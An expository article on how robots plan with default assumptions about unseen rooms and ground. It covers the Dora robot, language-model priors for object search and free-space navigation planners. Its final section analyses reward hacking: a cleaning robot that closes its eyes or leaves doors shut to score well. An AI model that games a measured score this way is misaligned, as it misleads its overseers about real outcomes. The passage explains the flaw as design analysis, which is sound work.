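Dora uses its laser to find places it could drive to but has not visited, and it marks each one on the map with a placeholder. It calculates a probability of 0.304 that one placeholder leads to a meeting room, based on the rooms it knows and its defaults about how rooms connect.

To plan a search of that meeting room, Dora has to refer to a room and a magazine that may not exist. Most planning programs need a complete list of objects before they start, so Dora begins with a supply of blank "virtual" rooms and objects, and the planner gives them properties as needed. Dora needs a larger supply for a building with many unknown rooms, whereas an open-universe model can generate any number of objects.

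The planner fills in these blanks with assumptive actions, which are plan steps that adopt an assumption and do nothing physical. Dora's first plan has four of them, followed by three ordinary steps.

| Step | Cost | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Assume that the placeholder leads to a meeting room | 0 | 0.304 |
| Let virtual room 2 be that meeting room | 0 | 1 |
| Assume that room 2 contains a magazine | 0 | 0.8 |
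| Let a virtual object be that magazine | 0 | 1 |
| Drive to the placeholder | 2 | 1 |
| Choose camera views of room 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Search room 2 | 200 | 1 |

The plan has a cost of 207 and works if both uncertain assumptions are true, which has probability 0.304 × 0.8 ≈ 0.243. Dora is more likely than that to find the magazine eventually, because the placeholder might lead to an office that happens to contain a magazine, and Dora will make another plan if this one fails.

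### What Dora knows and what it assumes

With the frames described earlier, a program got the same answer, "clean", for a floor it had inspected and a floor it had never seen. Dora marks known and assumed values differently. For a variable $v$, such as the position of the magazine, $K(v)$ means Dora knows the value of $v$, and $A(v,x)$ means the planner has assumed the value is $x$.

Dora's goal is for a magazine to exist and for Dora to know its position. An assumptive action can add only an $A$ mark, so Dora cannot reach the goal by assuming that the magazine is in room 2. It needs a physical action that will add a $K$ mark, and the planner's description of searching has a condition attached:

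$$\text{if } A(\text{position of magazine},\ \text{room 2}),\ \text{searching room 2 gives } K(\text{position of magazine}).$$

The planner can therefore expect a search to succeed only in a room where it has assumed the magazine is. Without the condition, it would expect to find the magazine by searching any room, and might keep sending Dora back to the nearest one.

Assumptive actions must also come before every physical action in the plan, because they are guesses about how the world is now, not how it will change. They cannot contradict a known fact or each other. If the cleaning robot used these marks, it could plan its evening on the assumption that the study floor is clean, but it would still have to look if its goal was to know whether the floor is clean.

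When the map already contains a probability for a particular room, Dora cannot replace it with the default. Suppose Dora has searched a meeting room, its views covered 95% of the places where the magazine could be, and its camera never misses anything. The probability that the magazine is in that room falls from 0.8 to

$$\frac{0.8\times0.05}{0.8\times0.05+0.2}\approx0.17.$$

Dora has to use this figure in its next plan, so the original 0.8 can no longer be a reason to return to the room. A default for meeting rooms in general still applies to any other meeting room Dora finds.

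### The price of an unlikely assumption

There are usually several sets of assumptions under which Dora could find the magazine. To choose between them, the planner looks for the plan $\pi$ with the lowest value of

$$c(\pi)=\sum_{a_i\in\pi}c(a_i)+\Big(1-\prod_{a_i\in\pi}\rho(a_i)\Big)R.$$

Here $c(a_i)$ is the cost of step $a_i$, $\rho(a_i)$ is its probability of success, and $R$ is the reward for reaching the goal. The second term is the expected loss of reward due to the chance that an assumption is false.

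For example, Dora could assume that it is standing in a meeting room, which has probability 0.24. A plan to search there for the magazine would succeed with probability 0.24 × 0.8 = 0.192. Suppose this plan costs 205, slightly less than the plan in the table, because Dora would not have to drive to the placeholder. If $R$ is 1,000, searching the current room scores 205 + 808 = 1,013. The plan in the table has a lower score, 207 + 757 = 964, so Dora drives to the placeholder. If $R$ were below about 39, Dora would search the room it was in.

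The same formula handles the problem that default logic had with eight unseen floors at once. If the floors are independent, a plan that needs all eight to be clean succeeds with probability 0.17, so the formula deducts 83% of the reward.

The score is only a rough estimate of the effort a plan will take. It includes all the effort of the search, even though Dora would skip the search if it found no meeting room. It also counts the whole reward as lost if an assumption is false, although Dora would then make another plan. A planner that considered every possible outcome would be more accurate but far too slow for a whole building.

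### From the first plan to a failed search

When Dora reaches the placeholder in the example, it finds that the place does not belong to a new room. This invalidates the plan, so Dora updates the map and makes a new plan. About three minutes into the run, it has found a meeting room, and the only uncertain assumption left in its plan is that the room contains a magazine.

Dora now switches to a second planner, which handles unreliable observations and can choose each view based on what the previous ones showed. Magazines tend to lie on raised surfaces such as tables, so Dora picks views that cover these surfaces and sorts the views into four groups. If the magazine is in the room, the best group has a 0.39 probability of showing it. If Dora looks there and doesn't see the magazine, the probability that it is in the room falls from 0.8 to 0.71, again assuming that the camera never misses.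 Dora keeps looking until this probability is high or low enough to decide.

In this run, Dora finds no magazine in the meeting room or in the office where it started. No placeholders remain that could lead to other rooms, so it gives up the search and sets itself a new goal of explaining why it failed.

### Explaining the failure and changing the defaults

Dora first compares what its plans predicted with what it observed. The plans predicted that searching the meeting room would reveal where the magazine was, but it did not. Dora then looks for a new set of assumptions that would have led to the observed result. It tests each set by simulating the physical actions it took, in the same order, and checking that they produce that result.

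An explanation can pass this test trivially by dropping the assumption that the magazine was in the room. The simulated search then fails like the real one, because under the closed-world assumption the planner treats the magazine as absent. But this does not establish where the magazine is. Hanheide and colleagues therefore require every explanation to assign a definite value to each initially unknown fact that could have changed the result, such as the magazine's position.

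The diagnostic layer supplies more realistic explanations. In ordinary planning, a move action always succeeds, but its diagnostic version succeeds only if the destination exists and nothing blocks the way. Dora can also assume a new default. In the magazine example, it proposes that meeting rooms usually have containers, that these containers usually hold magazines, that this meeting room has a container, and that the missing magazine is inside it.

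To check this, Dora plans to ask somebody. The plan needs a person, so the planner assumes there is one in the room, though the probability is only 0.2. After finding someone, Dora asks whether the room has a container and whether the magazine is in it. If the answers are yes, it adds these facts to the map. It then asks whether magazines are typically in containers and whether containers are typically in meeting rooms. A yes to either changes the default layer, which affects what Dora expects in other meeting rooms.

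When Dora has several possible explanations, it ranks them by multiplying the probabilities of their assumptions. In one test, a person had told Dora that it was in a meeting room, and the explanation with a container had a probability of 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.65. The simpler explanation that the room had no magazine would have had a probability of about 0.2, since the default probability that a meeting room has one was 0.8. In another test, Dora was fairly sure that it had searched an office and less sure that it had found a meeting room. It then gave a probability of 0.82 to the explanation that there was no magazine.

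Dora took the 0.8 in the container explanation from its existing default about magazines in meeting rooms. If that default is $d$, the container explanation has probability $0.81d$ and the absence of a magazine has probability $1-d$, so Dora rates the container explanation as more likely whenever $d$ is above about 0.55. A strong default is therefore partly shielded from contrary evidence, because the higher it is, the more readily Dora explains a failure to find a magazine by placing the magazine out of sight.

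The ranking also assumes a probability of 1 for the new default that meeting rooms have containers. Hanheide and colleagues say that how to set probabilities for new defaults is an open question. If this one were 0.3, the container explanation would fall to 0.19 and no longer rank first.

Even when a person confirms the explanation, Dora adds new defaults without recalculating the old one. A robot with a Beta distribution over the share of meeting rooms that contain magazines would lower its estimate a little after each room without any. Dora can learn the reason for a failure from a single conversation, which the Beta distribution does not allow, but Dora depends on that person's view of what is typical.

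### How well Dora worked

Hanheide and colleagues tested Dora on an office floor with two offices, a meeting room and a corridor. Operators could not help the robot, and five minutes without movement counted as a failure.

| Task | Runs | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Explore the whole floor | 7 | 7 |
| Identify the type of every room | 6 | 6 |
| Find a magazine in the meeting room | 14 | 7 |
| Find a magazine in an office | 7 | 4 |
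| Explain a failed search for a magazine placed out of sight | 7 | 6 |
| Verify an explanation | 2 | 1 |

They report 46 runs, 31 of them successful. The runs in the table add up to 43, so the total probably counts three of the failed searches twice, the second time as runs that Dora tried to explain.

Dora found the magazine in 11 of 21 searches. Successful searches took about 22 minutes on average (1,340 seconds, with a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 555 seconds), including about five minutes of planning. Of the ten failures, five were because replanning took too long, three because of errors in perception, and two because the battery went flat. Planning was slowest when Dora's estimates of the types of room it had found were very uncertain.

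One successful run came close to the time limit. Dora started in an office, looked into the second office, recognised its type and moved on. It reached the meeting room after about 14 minutes but thought the room might well be another office, so it spent over four minutes planning what to do next. It decided to ask someone what the room was, found nobody, searched anyway and saw the magazine on a table.

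For most objects, Hanheide and colleagues took the likely rooms from a database in which people had listed what they associate with each type of room, and estimated the probabilities from image searches. But they set the 0.8 for magazines, the default that led Dora to the meeting room, by hand. They did this because the camera software recognised only objects with flat surfaces, and they had no such object that was common in meeting rooms and rare in offices. Dora's searches therefore test how it uses a default, but they don't show that it could have obtained a good one.

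In seven searches, the magazine was in an office, where Dora's default gave it a probability of only 0.0475. Dora succeeded in four of these, or 57% (the paper prints 43%), compared with half of the searches where the magazine was in the expected room. This is weak evidence that a misleading default does little harm, because there were few searches and only three rooms, so Dora could reach the right one even if it tried the others first. Search times would show the harm more clearly, but the paper gives a single average for all 11 successes.

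### When the explanation is wrong

Hanheide and colleagues report that Dora explained nine of ten failed searches, but their detailed results show explanations for only eight. In one of the other two, Dora ran out of memory, and in the other it mistook something else for the magazine and so believed it had succeeded.

False explanations also counted as found. In all seven runs of this test, the magazine was on a shelf in the meeting room where Dora could not see it. Dora produced explanations in six runs, but it concluded in only two that the magazine was in a container. In the other four, its leading explanations were that it could not reach some place or that there was no magazine.

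Dora made its most instructive mistake during an ordinary search, when the magazine was in an office. A perception error caused Dora to delete the placeholder that would have led it there. It searched the meeting room, found nothing, and concluded that the magazine must be inside a container. Hanheide and colleagues call this explanation sensible, given how strongly Dora expected magazines in meeting rooms. But the fault was in Dora's map of the building. If Dora had accepted the explanation without checking, it would then have expected containers with magazines in every other meeting room.

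Dora's questions are meant to prevent this. It completed all four questions in one of the two verification tests and stopped after the second question in the other. The first two answers were enough to locate the magazine, and the last two concerned the defaults. However, Dora cannot check an explanation that something does not exist, so it could not have tested its own conclusion that there was no magazine.

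### Defaults from language models

Hanheide (2015) noted in *new AIJ paper available online* that Dora's experiments ended long before the paper came out. Robot designers can now ask a language model for a default assumption about almost any object. *SemNav* (2025) describes a robot that shows GPT-4o its camera view and asks for a single number, the likelihood of finding the target in that direction. The system in *Tru-POMDP* (2025) is closer to Dora, because a language model proposes places where unseen objects might be, with a probability for each, and a separate planner decides what to do.

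Agarwal, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Where to Look*, tested this approach on a two-armed robot in a real office of about six metres by five. Their system, SSF, divides the room into small cells and estimates the probability that the target is in each one. A cell that SSF has identified as hidden behind something starts at about 0.3. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, then estimates how likely each visible object is to contain or conceal the target. If it gives a drawer a probability of 0.8, SSF multiplies the odds for the cells inside by 0.8/0.2 = 4, which raises their probability from 0.3 to 0.63.

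| Where the target was | SSF | Geometry only | Language-model planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| In plain sight | 4/4 | 4/4 | 2/4 |
| In a pile of similar things | 4/4 | 2/4 | 3/4 |
| In a closed container | 4/4 | 2/4 | 1/4 |
| Fallen on the floor | 2/4 | 0/4 | 1/4 |
| Total | 14/16 | 8/16 | 7/16 |

The version that used only geometry wasted time on large hidden spaces unrelated to the target. The language-model planner chose its next move from a list of objects the robot had already seen, and tended to keep investigating those instead of exploring. Each method attempted the same 16 tasks, and SSF completed every task that either of the others completed. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but all the tasks took place in one room.

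SSF's two failures show how a default can make a robot miss an unusual case. A glue bottle had fallen into a small gap on the floor beside a drawer. The gap was not part of any object on the robot's list, so the vision-language model gave it no score and its cells kept their low starting probability. SSF also adds up the probabilities of all the cells an action would reveal. Viewing 100 cells with probability 0.63 scores 63, while viewing 20 cells with probability 0.3 scores 6, so the robot kept choosing larger and more promising places.

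Unlike Dora, SSF combines its observations and the model's predictions in a single number. If the model gives the drawer another 0.8 from a new angle, SSF multiplies the odds by 4 again, and the probability rises to 0.87. Some of this increase may reflect new evidence, since another angle can reveal what is next to the drawer. But if both scores reflect only that staplers are usually in drawers, SSF counts the same default twice. Agarwal and colleagues reduce the problem by ignoring views from nearly the same position. Once the robot has looked inside and found empty space, SSF lowers the starting probability for those cells to about 0.001, but it still applies the model's scores. Two scores of 0.8 would raise the probability only to about 0.02, while a single score of 0.999 would raise it to about 0.5. Even then, the robot would not return to the drawer, because SSF counts only unobserved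 cells when it chooses where to look.

A success rate is less informative when a robot can search everywhere. In a real two-room home, the system in *CMAR-search* (2026) and an earlier language-model system both found the target every time, so the comparison had to be about effort. Paudel, Khanal and colleagues (2026), in *Object Search in Partially-Known Environments via LLM-informed Model-based Planning and Prompt Selection*, measured the distance a robot travelled. Their robot knows where the furniture is but not what is in it. A language model estimates the probability $P$ that each piece contains the target, and the planner calculates

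$$\text{expected cost}=\text{cost of this search}+(1-P)\times\text{expected cost of continuing}.$$

Suppose a mop is in a cupboard 2 metres away with probability 0.3 or in a storeroom 10 metres away with probability 0.7, and the two are 10 metres apart. Trying the cupboard first means travelling 2 + 0.7 × 10 = 9 metres on average, while trying the storeroom first means travelling 10 + 0.3 × 10 = 13. The robot should therefore start with the cupboard, even though the mop is less likely to be there. Dora's formula has no term for the travel a second attempt would require, so the robot can miss this kind of saving.

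In 150 simulated homes, the best version of this planner travelled 39% less than a robot that always went to the nearest unsearched furniture. It travelled 7.6% less than a second robot, which used the same language model, one of Google's Gemini models, to choose where to go next. However, when the prompt left out the description of the home, the planner travelled 14% further than the second robot. In five searches of a real apartment, using GPT-5, the planner averaged about 15 metres and the second robot averaged 21.

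Language models seem better at predicting which room an object is in than where in the room it is. Miura (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models as Spatial Priors for Object-Goal Navigation*, had two models generate furnished rooms and used the objects' positions to guide simulated searches of real room layouts. This reduced the area searched, but by less than a third as much as using positions from other real rooms did.

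### Homes that break the pattern

Neither Agarwal and colleagues nor Paudel and colleagues tested homes whose residents keep things in unusual places. *When to Personalize Household Object Search* (2026) argues that where objects are depends on both the type of room and the resident's habits. It warns that a language model asked to simulate residents may reproduce its own common sense instead of what people do, and that the resulting defaults can make a search worse.

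Following defaults could be worse than having none. The apartment in Paudel and colleagues' test had nine pieces of furniture to search. A robot that searched them in random order would need five tries on average to find the target. A robot that followed the language model's ranking would need nine tries to find a resident's phone if she kept it in the place the model ranks least likely.

*Discovery-Probability Graph Planning for Embodied Agents in Tasks with Hidden Cooperation Requirements* (2026) accounts for unusual homes by stating in the model's prompt that household knowledge is only a "soft prior" and that objects may be in atypical rooms. This may stop the model from ruling out a room, but it gives the robot no information about what is normal in a particular home.

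A robot that works in the same home every day could learn this by treating the model's answer as a prior and updating it. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.8 that a mug is in the kitchen, and the robot then finds the mug somewhere else ten times in a row. If the prior has the weight of ten observations, the estimate falls to 8/20 = 0.4, and the kitchen may still be the first place the robot looks. If the prior has the weight of 2.5 observations, the estimate falls to 2/12.5 = 0.16. The designer has to choose this weight separately, because the probability of 0.8 doesn't determine how quickly the robot should revise it.

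## Unseen ground treated as passable

To fetch a mug from another room, a robot may have to drive over ground it has not seen. The default then concerns whether the robot can cross that ground.

*Robust Robotic Exploration and Mapping Using Generative Occupancy Map Synthesis* (2025) classifies each cell of an occupancy grid, the usual map for robot navigation, as free, occupied or unknown. A depth camera measures the distance to the nearest surface in each direction, so the cells between the camera and the surface are free, the cell at the surface is occupied, and those behind it stay unknown. Although the map can keep unknown cells separate, a route planner must either allow or forbid routes through them.

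Under the free-space assumption, a robot treats cells it has not seen as free, so it may plan a route through them. *Analysis of Greedy Robot-Navigation Methods*, by Mudgal, Tovey and Koenig, describes how the algorithm D* (short for Dynamic A*) applies this assumption. The robot plans the shortest route to its goal that avoids every cell it knows to be blocked, and starts driving. If it finds a blocked cell on the route, it adds the cell to its map and replans from its current position. It stops when it reaches the goal, or when no route is left even with all unknown cells counted as free. Each new plan follows the discovery of another blocked cell, so on a finite map the robot cannot replan forever.

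Treating unseen ground as passable is a closed-world assumption about obstacles, since the robot counts any ground it does not know to be blocked as open. The assumption has worked well outdoors. In 1995 an autonomous off-road vehicle used the D* path-planning algorithm to drive 1,410 metres to its goal across unknown flat terrain with slag heaps, trees, rocks and debris.

Replanning has to be fast, because the robot may do it every few metres. In *Greedy On-Line Planning*, Koenig (2002) presents a method that reuses the parts of the previous search unaffected by a new obstacle. In his tests on small grids, it examined about 19 cells per search, compared with 68 for an ordinary search from scratch, and took half the time. *Fast Replanning for Navigation in Unknown Terrain* describes D* Lite, an algorithm that is simpler than D* but moves the robot the same way.

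### The price of a blocked corridor

Suppose the cleaning robot can reach a room by a known route of 16 m or through an unseen corridor that would make the trip 10 m. If the corridor is blocked after 8 m, the robot drives 8 m in, 8 m back and then 16 m by the known route, 32 m in all. Let $p$ be the probability of a block. Trying the corridor is shorter on average if

$$10(1-p)+32p<16,\quad\text{that is, if}\quad p<\tfrac{6}{22}\approx0.27.$$

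If the robot gave unseen corridors the same 0.8 it gives unseen floors, it would expect to travel 14.4 m and should try the corridor.

The limit depends on how soon the robot notices the obstacle. If it can see the obstacle from 6 m away, it turns back after 2 m and travels 20 m in all. The corridor is then worth trying as long as $p$ is below 0.6.

The better choice also depends on how often the robot makes the trip. Suppose it will go to the room ten times and the corridor is either open or blocked throughout. A robot that tries the corridor first travels 100 m in total if the corridor is open and 32 + 9 × 16 = 176 m if it is blocked, because the robot makes the mistake only once. Ten trips by the known route total 160 m. The corridor is now the better choice for any $p$ below about 0.79, so a robot that expects to return can sensibly try a corridor that is probably blocked.

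Now suppose that the hidden fault is an open stairwell, and that falling into it is as bad as 1,000 m of travel. For a single trip the condition becomes

$$10(1-p)+1000p<16,\quad\text{that is,}\quad p<\tfrac{6}{990}\approx0.006.$$

A robot that is 99% sure the corridor is passable should therefore still take the long way round. If the fall would wreck the robot, future trips are a weaker reason to try the corridor, because the robot may not be able to use what it learns.

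### How far the assumption can lead a robot astray

In a building with many passages, the robot can wrongly assume that one passage after another is open. Suppose it stands at the west end of a 10 m corridor and has a floor plan that does not show which passages are blocked. Two passages, 5 m and 27 m long, lead to the goal from the west end, and two more, 16 m and 38 m long, lead there from the east end. All except the 38 m passage are blocked just inside the entrance.

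The robot tries the 5 m western passage first and finds it blocked. The other western passage would now take 27 m, but crossing to the east would take only 10 + 16 = 26 m, so it crosses. That passage is blocked too. The other eastern passage would take 38 m, and going back west would take 10 + 27 = 37 m, so the robot goes back. It finds the second western passage blocked as well, crosses a third time and reaches the goal after travelling 68 m. If it had checked both western passages before crossing, it would have travelled only 48 m.

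Koenig, Smirnov and Tovey (2003), in *Performance Bounds for Planning in Unknown Terrain*, studied how bad this can get. A robot that searches systematically, backing out of each dead end to the last junction, needs a number of moves at most proportional to $n$, the number of cells. They proved that on some maps the free-space assumption does worse than the best method by a factor of at least the order of

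$$\frac{\log n}{\log\log n},$$

and that the factor never exceeds the order of $\sqrt n$. The map in the first proof was physically unrealistic, as Tovey, Greenberg and Koenig (2003), in *Improved Analysis of D*, acknowledge, because its distances could not occur on a real map. They showed that the lower bound is no smaller on ordinary grids.

Such a factor grows very slowly. Koenig gives figures for a related method, which always drives to the nearest unvisited cell, on a family of maps designed to make it perform badly. The robot makes 207 moves on a map with 80 cells, or 2.6 per cell, and 4.9 per cell on a map with 30.8 billion cells. This suggests that in a building of ordinary size, the worst case adds some travel but not enough to justify abandoning the assumption.

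Mudgal and colleagues later lowered the upper limit on total travel to the order of $n\log n$ for grids. Their proof starts with a robot that has stopped in front of a blocked cell. The old route from just beyond that cell to the goal is still the shortest one from there, so the block adds at most the distance round to the far side. The robot's total travel is therefore at most $n$ plus the sum of these detours. A detour of length $w$ requires a loop of about that length with no short cut across it, and a flat map of $n$ cells has room for at most about $2n/w$ detours of length $w$ or more. Adding this up over all lengths gives

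$$\sum_{w=1}^{n}\frac{2n}{w}\approx 2n\ln n.$$

The four passages show the same limit. Each after the first has to be 11 m longer than the one before to make the robot cross back over the corridor, so three crossings require 86 m of passages in total.

*Sensor-Based Planning with the Freespace Assumption* (1997) presents Basic-VECA, an algorithm with a stronger guarantee. It performs well on average, its worst case is within a constant factor of the best possible, and the user chooses the constant.

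### Treating unknown ground as blocked

The opposite default is to treat every unknown cell as an obstacle. A robot that follows it never drives into something it has not seen, but it cannot plan a route to a goal beyond the ground it has observed. In the example, it takes the 16 m route every day and never learns whether the corridor is open.

The agent can still drive to a frontier, the boundary between free and unknown cells, look further and add what it sees to the map. But it needs a separate rule for choosing a frontier, and that rule may send it away from its goal.

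*FASTER* (Tordesillas, Lopez and colleagues, 2020) lists results for both defaults in ten simulated forests, each 50 m by 50 m. Another research group supplied the figures for these two planners.

| Unknown space counts as | Reached the goal | Average distance | Longest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 9 of 10 | 105.3 m | 126.4 m |
| Occupied | 9 of 10 | 155.8 m | 267.9 m |

The distances cover only the flights that reached the goal. The cautious default made these flights about 50% longer and did not make the planner more likely to reach the goal.

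Caution also limits speed, because the robot must always be able to stop within the space it has seen. To stop from speed $v$ with maximum braking $a$, it needs a distance of $v^2/2a$. A drone that can brake at 6 m/s² needs 3 m to stop from 6 m/s and 5.3 m from 8 m/s. If it can see only 3 m past a corner, it has to slow to 6 m/s before the corner even if the space beyond is empty.

### An optimistic plan with a safe way to stop

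FASTER is a planner for drones that treats unknown space as free in some steps and as blocked in others. It first finds the shortest route around the known obstacles, counting unknown space as free. It then plans a fast trajectory along part of this route, which may run through unknown space. Finally, it plans a backup that branches off before the first trajectory enters unknown space and stops inside observed free space.

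The drone flies the first trajectory only as far as the branching point and makes a new pair of plans on the way. If the new plans are ready in time, it switches to them; otherwise, it follows the backup and stops. FASTER puts the branching point as late as it can while leaving enough distance to brake, so the drone rarely has to slow down for the backup.

Tordesillas and colleagues prove that the drone never commits to a path through an obstacle, provided its map has no errors and nothing in the world moves, which excludes cases such as a person walking out of a doorway. At each step, the drone either adopts a new path through observed free space or keeps its old one, which was free when the drone adopted it and stays free because nothing moves.

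In one simulation, a drone approached a corner at 4.8 m/s. With FASTER, it flew the next stretch at up to 6.02 m/s, while a planner restricted to observed free space reached 5.06 m/s. In another simulation, an obstacle stood just behind a corner, and the drone could not fully see the obstacle until it turned. Tordesillas and colleagues flew the drone five times at each speed limit, with and without the backup.

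| Speed limit | Flights without a crash, with backup | Without backup |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 6 m/s | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| 8 m/s | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

At 4 m/s the drone had time to replan after it saw the obstacle, so the optimistic plan alone did no harm. The drone flew only five times at each speed, but the difference at 8 m/s is too large to attribute to chance.

In the ten forests, FASTER reached the goal every time and flew 77.6 m on average. It took 29.2 seconds, less than half the 61.2 seconds the group's previous planner needed. The two planners in the earlier table differ from FASTER in more than how they treat unknown space, so the comparison with them is harder to interpret.

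The backup does not prevent detours. In a simulated office, the drone entered one of the last rooms and had to turn back, so it flew 43.9 m, compared with 41.5 m under the previous planner. It still finished about 30% sooner. A ground robot using FASTER drove into a real dead end because it could not see the far wall, then turned round and found another way to its goal.

Real drones flew among poles and cardboard boxes at up to 7.8 m/s, and the ground robot reached its top speed of about 2 m/s. The vehicles got their positions from an external motion-capture system, which most buildings don't have. Errors in position would cause errors in the map, and the safety proof assumes there are none.

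### Empty space is not always floor

A drone can safely enter any empty space large enough for it, but a wheeled robot also needs something underneath to bear its weight. A stairwell contains no obstacle at the robot's height. If the map records only obstacles, and not whether the ground can support the robot, it marks the space above the stairs as free, and even the robot's backup path may lead over the edge.

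The mathematical guarantees for the free-space assumption do not cover this case. Koenig's argument that the robot will reach its goal requires "safely explorable" terrain, where no move leaves the robot unable to continue. The travel bounds of Koenig and colleagues also treat the map as an undirected graph, in which the robot can reverse every step, but a robot that drives off a ledge cannot get back up.

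A sensor that detects the edge in time turns the fall into an ordinary detour. Suppose the robot stops at the stairwell after 8 m, turns back and travels 32 m in all, unless the sensor misses the edge with probability $m$. The corridor is then worth trying if

$$p<\frac{6}{32(1-m)+1000m-10}.$$

| Chance that the sensor misses the edge | Highest acceptable chance of a stairwell |
|---|---|
| 0 | 27% |
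| 1% | 19% |
| 10% | 5% |
| 100% | 0.6% |

With a reliable sensor, the robot can be nearly as optimistic about stairwells as about boxes. The sensor must also detect edges from beyond the robot's braking distance at its current speed, or the robot won't be able to stop in time.

### Predicting the unseen part of the map

Both defaults treat all unknown cells alike, although buildings are fairly regular. A corridor usually continues in a straight line, and each door in an evenly spaced row probably leads to a room. Several recent systems use such patterns to estimate what lies beyond the robot's view, much as Dora used the types of nearby rooms to guess where a doorway led.

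As with the eight unseen floors, a separate probability for each cell is not enough to choose a route. Suppose an unseen corridor is 40 cells long, the robot can pass only if every cell is free, and each cell is occupied with probability 0.01. If the cells were independent, the corridor would be open with probability $0.99^{40}\approx0.67$, and the robot should take the known route. But obstacles tend to fill several neighbouring cells. If the corridor contains at most one obstacle, and an obstacle always fills four cells, the same average rate means the corridor is open with probability 0.9, and the robot should try it.

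One solution is to generate several complete maps and evaluate the plan in each. *Fast Navigation Through Occluded Spaces via Language-Conditioned Map Prediction* (2025) describes an earlier system, MapEx, that predicts multiple plausible maps from a partial one and uses them to choose frontiers that should reveal a lot. If two of ten predicted maps show the robot's corridor blocked, the robot can estimate a 0.2 probability of blockage and expect to travel 14.4 m if it tries the corridor. If four do, that expected distance rises to 18.8 m, and the robot should take the known route instead.

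*MAPLE* (2026) also compares frontiers across several possible maps, but it generates them without a trained model. Learned models can make useful predictions, but they need training beforehand and the robot has to run them repeatedly as it explores. *MAPLE* also warns that more accurate map prediction does not always make exploration more efficient. A likely reason is that accuracy scores count every cell equally, while a decision may depend on very few. A model could predict every wall of an office correctly but get one closed door wrong, and the robot would still drive 8 m unnecessarily.

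Evidence about unseen ground can also come from people. The system in *Fast Navigation Through Occluded Spaces via Language-Conditioned Map Prediction* infers from a spoken or written instruction which space beyond the robot's view is free. It then picks an intermediate goal there and uses a standard planner to reach it. If somebody tells the robot to go past the kitchen and turn right, for example, there is presumably an opening on the right. The inference depends on the instruction being accurate, and the person giving it may not know that someone has since locked a door on the route.

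If the robot stores a predicted free cell as if it had seen it, a planner such as FASTER may run its backup path through space that is only predicted to be free. If the map marks predicted cells separately, the optimistic trajectory can use them while the backup stays on observed ground, and a wrong prediction only delays the robot.

Prediction is least helpful for rare and disastrous faults. Taking the corridor without an edge sensor is justified only if the chance of a stairwell is below 0.6%, and ten predicted maps cannot establish that. If the model put a stairwell in 0.6% of its maps, even a set of 500 would contain none about 5% of the time. The robot would also need to know that stairwells are as common in this building as in the predicted maps. A model that predicts only whether cells are free or occupied would never predict a stairwell.

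## When the goal concerns floors the agent cannot see

In the examples so far, a wrong guess about an unseen floor led to a detour, a failed search or a room left dirty for an evening. The robot did better when its guesses were accurate, so it had a reason to check the ones that mattered. It can lose that reason if a designer scores it on the number of clean floors and counts them using the robot's own observations or beliefs.

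Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, describe an office-cleaning robot that is rewarded for not seeing any messes and can collect the full reward by closing its eyes. They attribute this to what they call partially observed goals. Research on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, usually assumes that the agent experiences its reward directly, even if it observes only part of its environment. But this robot's task is to make a real office clean, and it can check the result only through imperfect senses. Its designer therefore bases the reward on something measurable, such as the number of messes in view. Capping the reward doesn't help, because the robot gets no more than the ordinary maximum by closing its eyes.

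### Three scores for eight closed doors

Take one of the eight unseen floors, which is clean with probability 0.8. Let a clean floor be worth 1 point and cleaning a dirty one subtract $c$ points, where $c$ is between 0 and 1. Assume that opening the door subtracts no points, that one look shows for certain whether the floor is clean, that cleaning always works, and that the robot can change its beliefs or its default only by looking and cleaning.

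The designer could score the agent in three ways at the end of the evening. "Messes seen" subtracts a point for each mess in view. "Floors believed clean" adds a point for each floor that the world model lists as clean, which under the default rule is all eight. "Expected number clean" adds up each floor's probability of being clean, which gives 8 × 0.8 = 6.4. The table shows the average result for one room, after subtracting the penalty for any cleaning.

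| Score | Door stays shut | Robot looks | Robot looks and cleans any dirt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messes seen | 0 | −0.2 | −0.2$c$ |
| Floors believed clean | 1 | 0.8 | 1 − 0.2$c$ |
| Expected number clean | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 − 0.2$c$ |

A robot that scores a point for each floor it believes is clean already has the point for a room before it opens the door. If it opened the door, it would find dirt one time in five, and would then either lose the point or give up $c$ to keep it. Looking can never raise its score, so the robot leaves all eight doors shut and scores 8.

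With the expected number clean, looking alone makes no difference on average, because the score rises to 1 four times in five and falls to 0 otherwise. Looking and then cleaning gains

$$(1-0.2c)-0.8=0.2(1-c),$$

which is positive whenever cleaning a floor costs less than the floor is worth. If $c$ is 0.1, the robot gains 0.18 per room.

Under this score, the robot looks only because what it finds can change what it does next. It could mop every room without looking, which gains 0.2 − $c$ per room, or 0.1 if $c$ is 0.1. Looking first is better because the robot then avoids mopping floors that are already clean. If mopping carried no penalty, the robot would have no reason to look. Cifuentes's proof uses an extreme case in which an agent can do as well as possible on the goals by choosing one first action and then moving at random, ignoring every observation. He warns that the result might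 fail if the goals also penalised slowness.

A designer could easily miss the fault in "floors believed clean" during testing, because the robot neglects only the rooms it hasn't seen. It still cleans the kitchen, since it knows that floor is dirty and gains 1 − $c$ by cleaning it. The fault gets worse if the robot lets old observations expire. With the invented rates from the first section, a floor last seen dirty is more likely than not to be clean after about two days. If the world model then lists the floor as clean, the robot can earn the kitchen's point by staying away, without cleaning it.

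The assumption that the robot can't alter its beliefs also matters. Suppose it could raise its default from 0.8 to 1. If the designer calculates the score from the robot's beliefs after the change, the expected number of clean floors rises from 6.4 to 8, although no floor has changed. A robot that judged this plan by its present beliefs would still expect 6.4 clean floors, so it would gain nothing from the change.

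A simplified score does harm when it reverses the order of two options. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) gives the example of a robot that cleans a house. Cleaning the attic is really worth 1, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 3, but a simplified score leads the robot to prefer cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, to cleaning the kitchen alone. Scoring the robot on "floors believed clean" causes a similar reversal when a room behind a shut door ranks above one the robot has checked and cleaned.

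### When the agent controls the evidence

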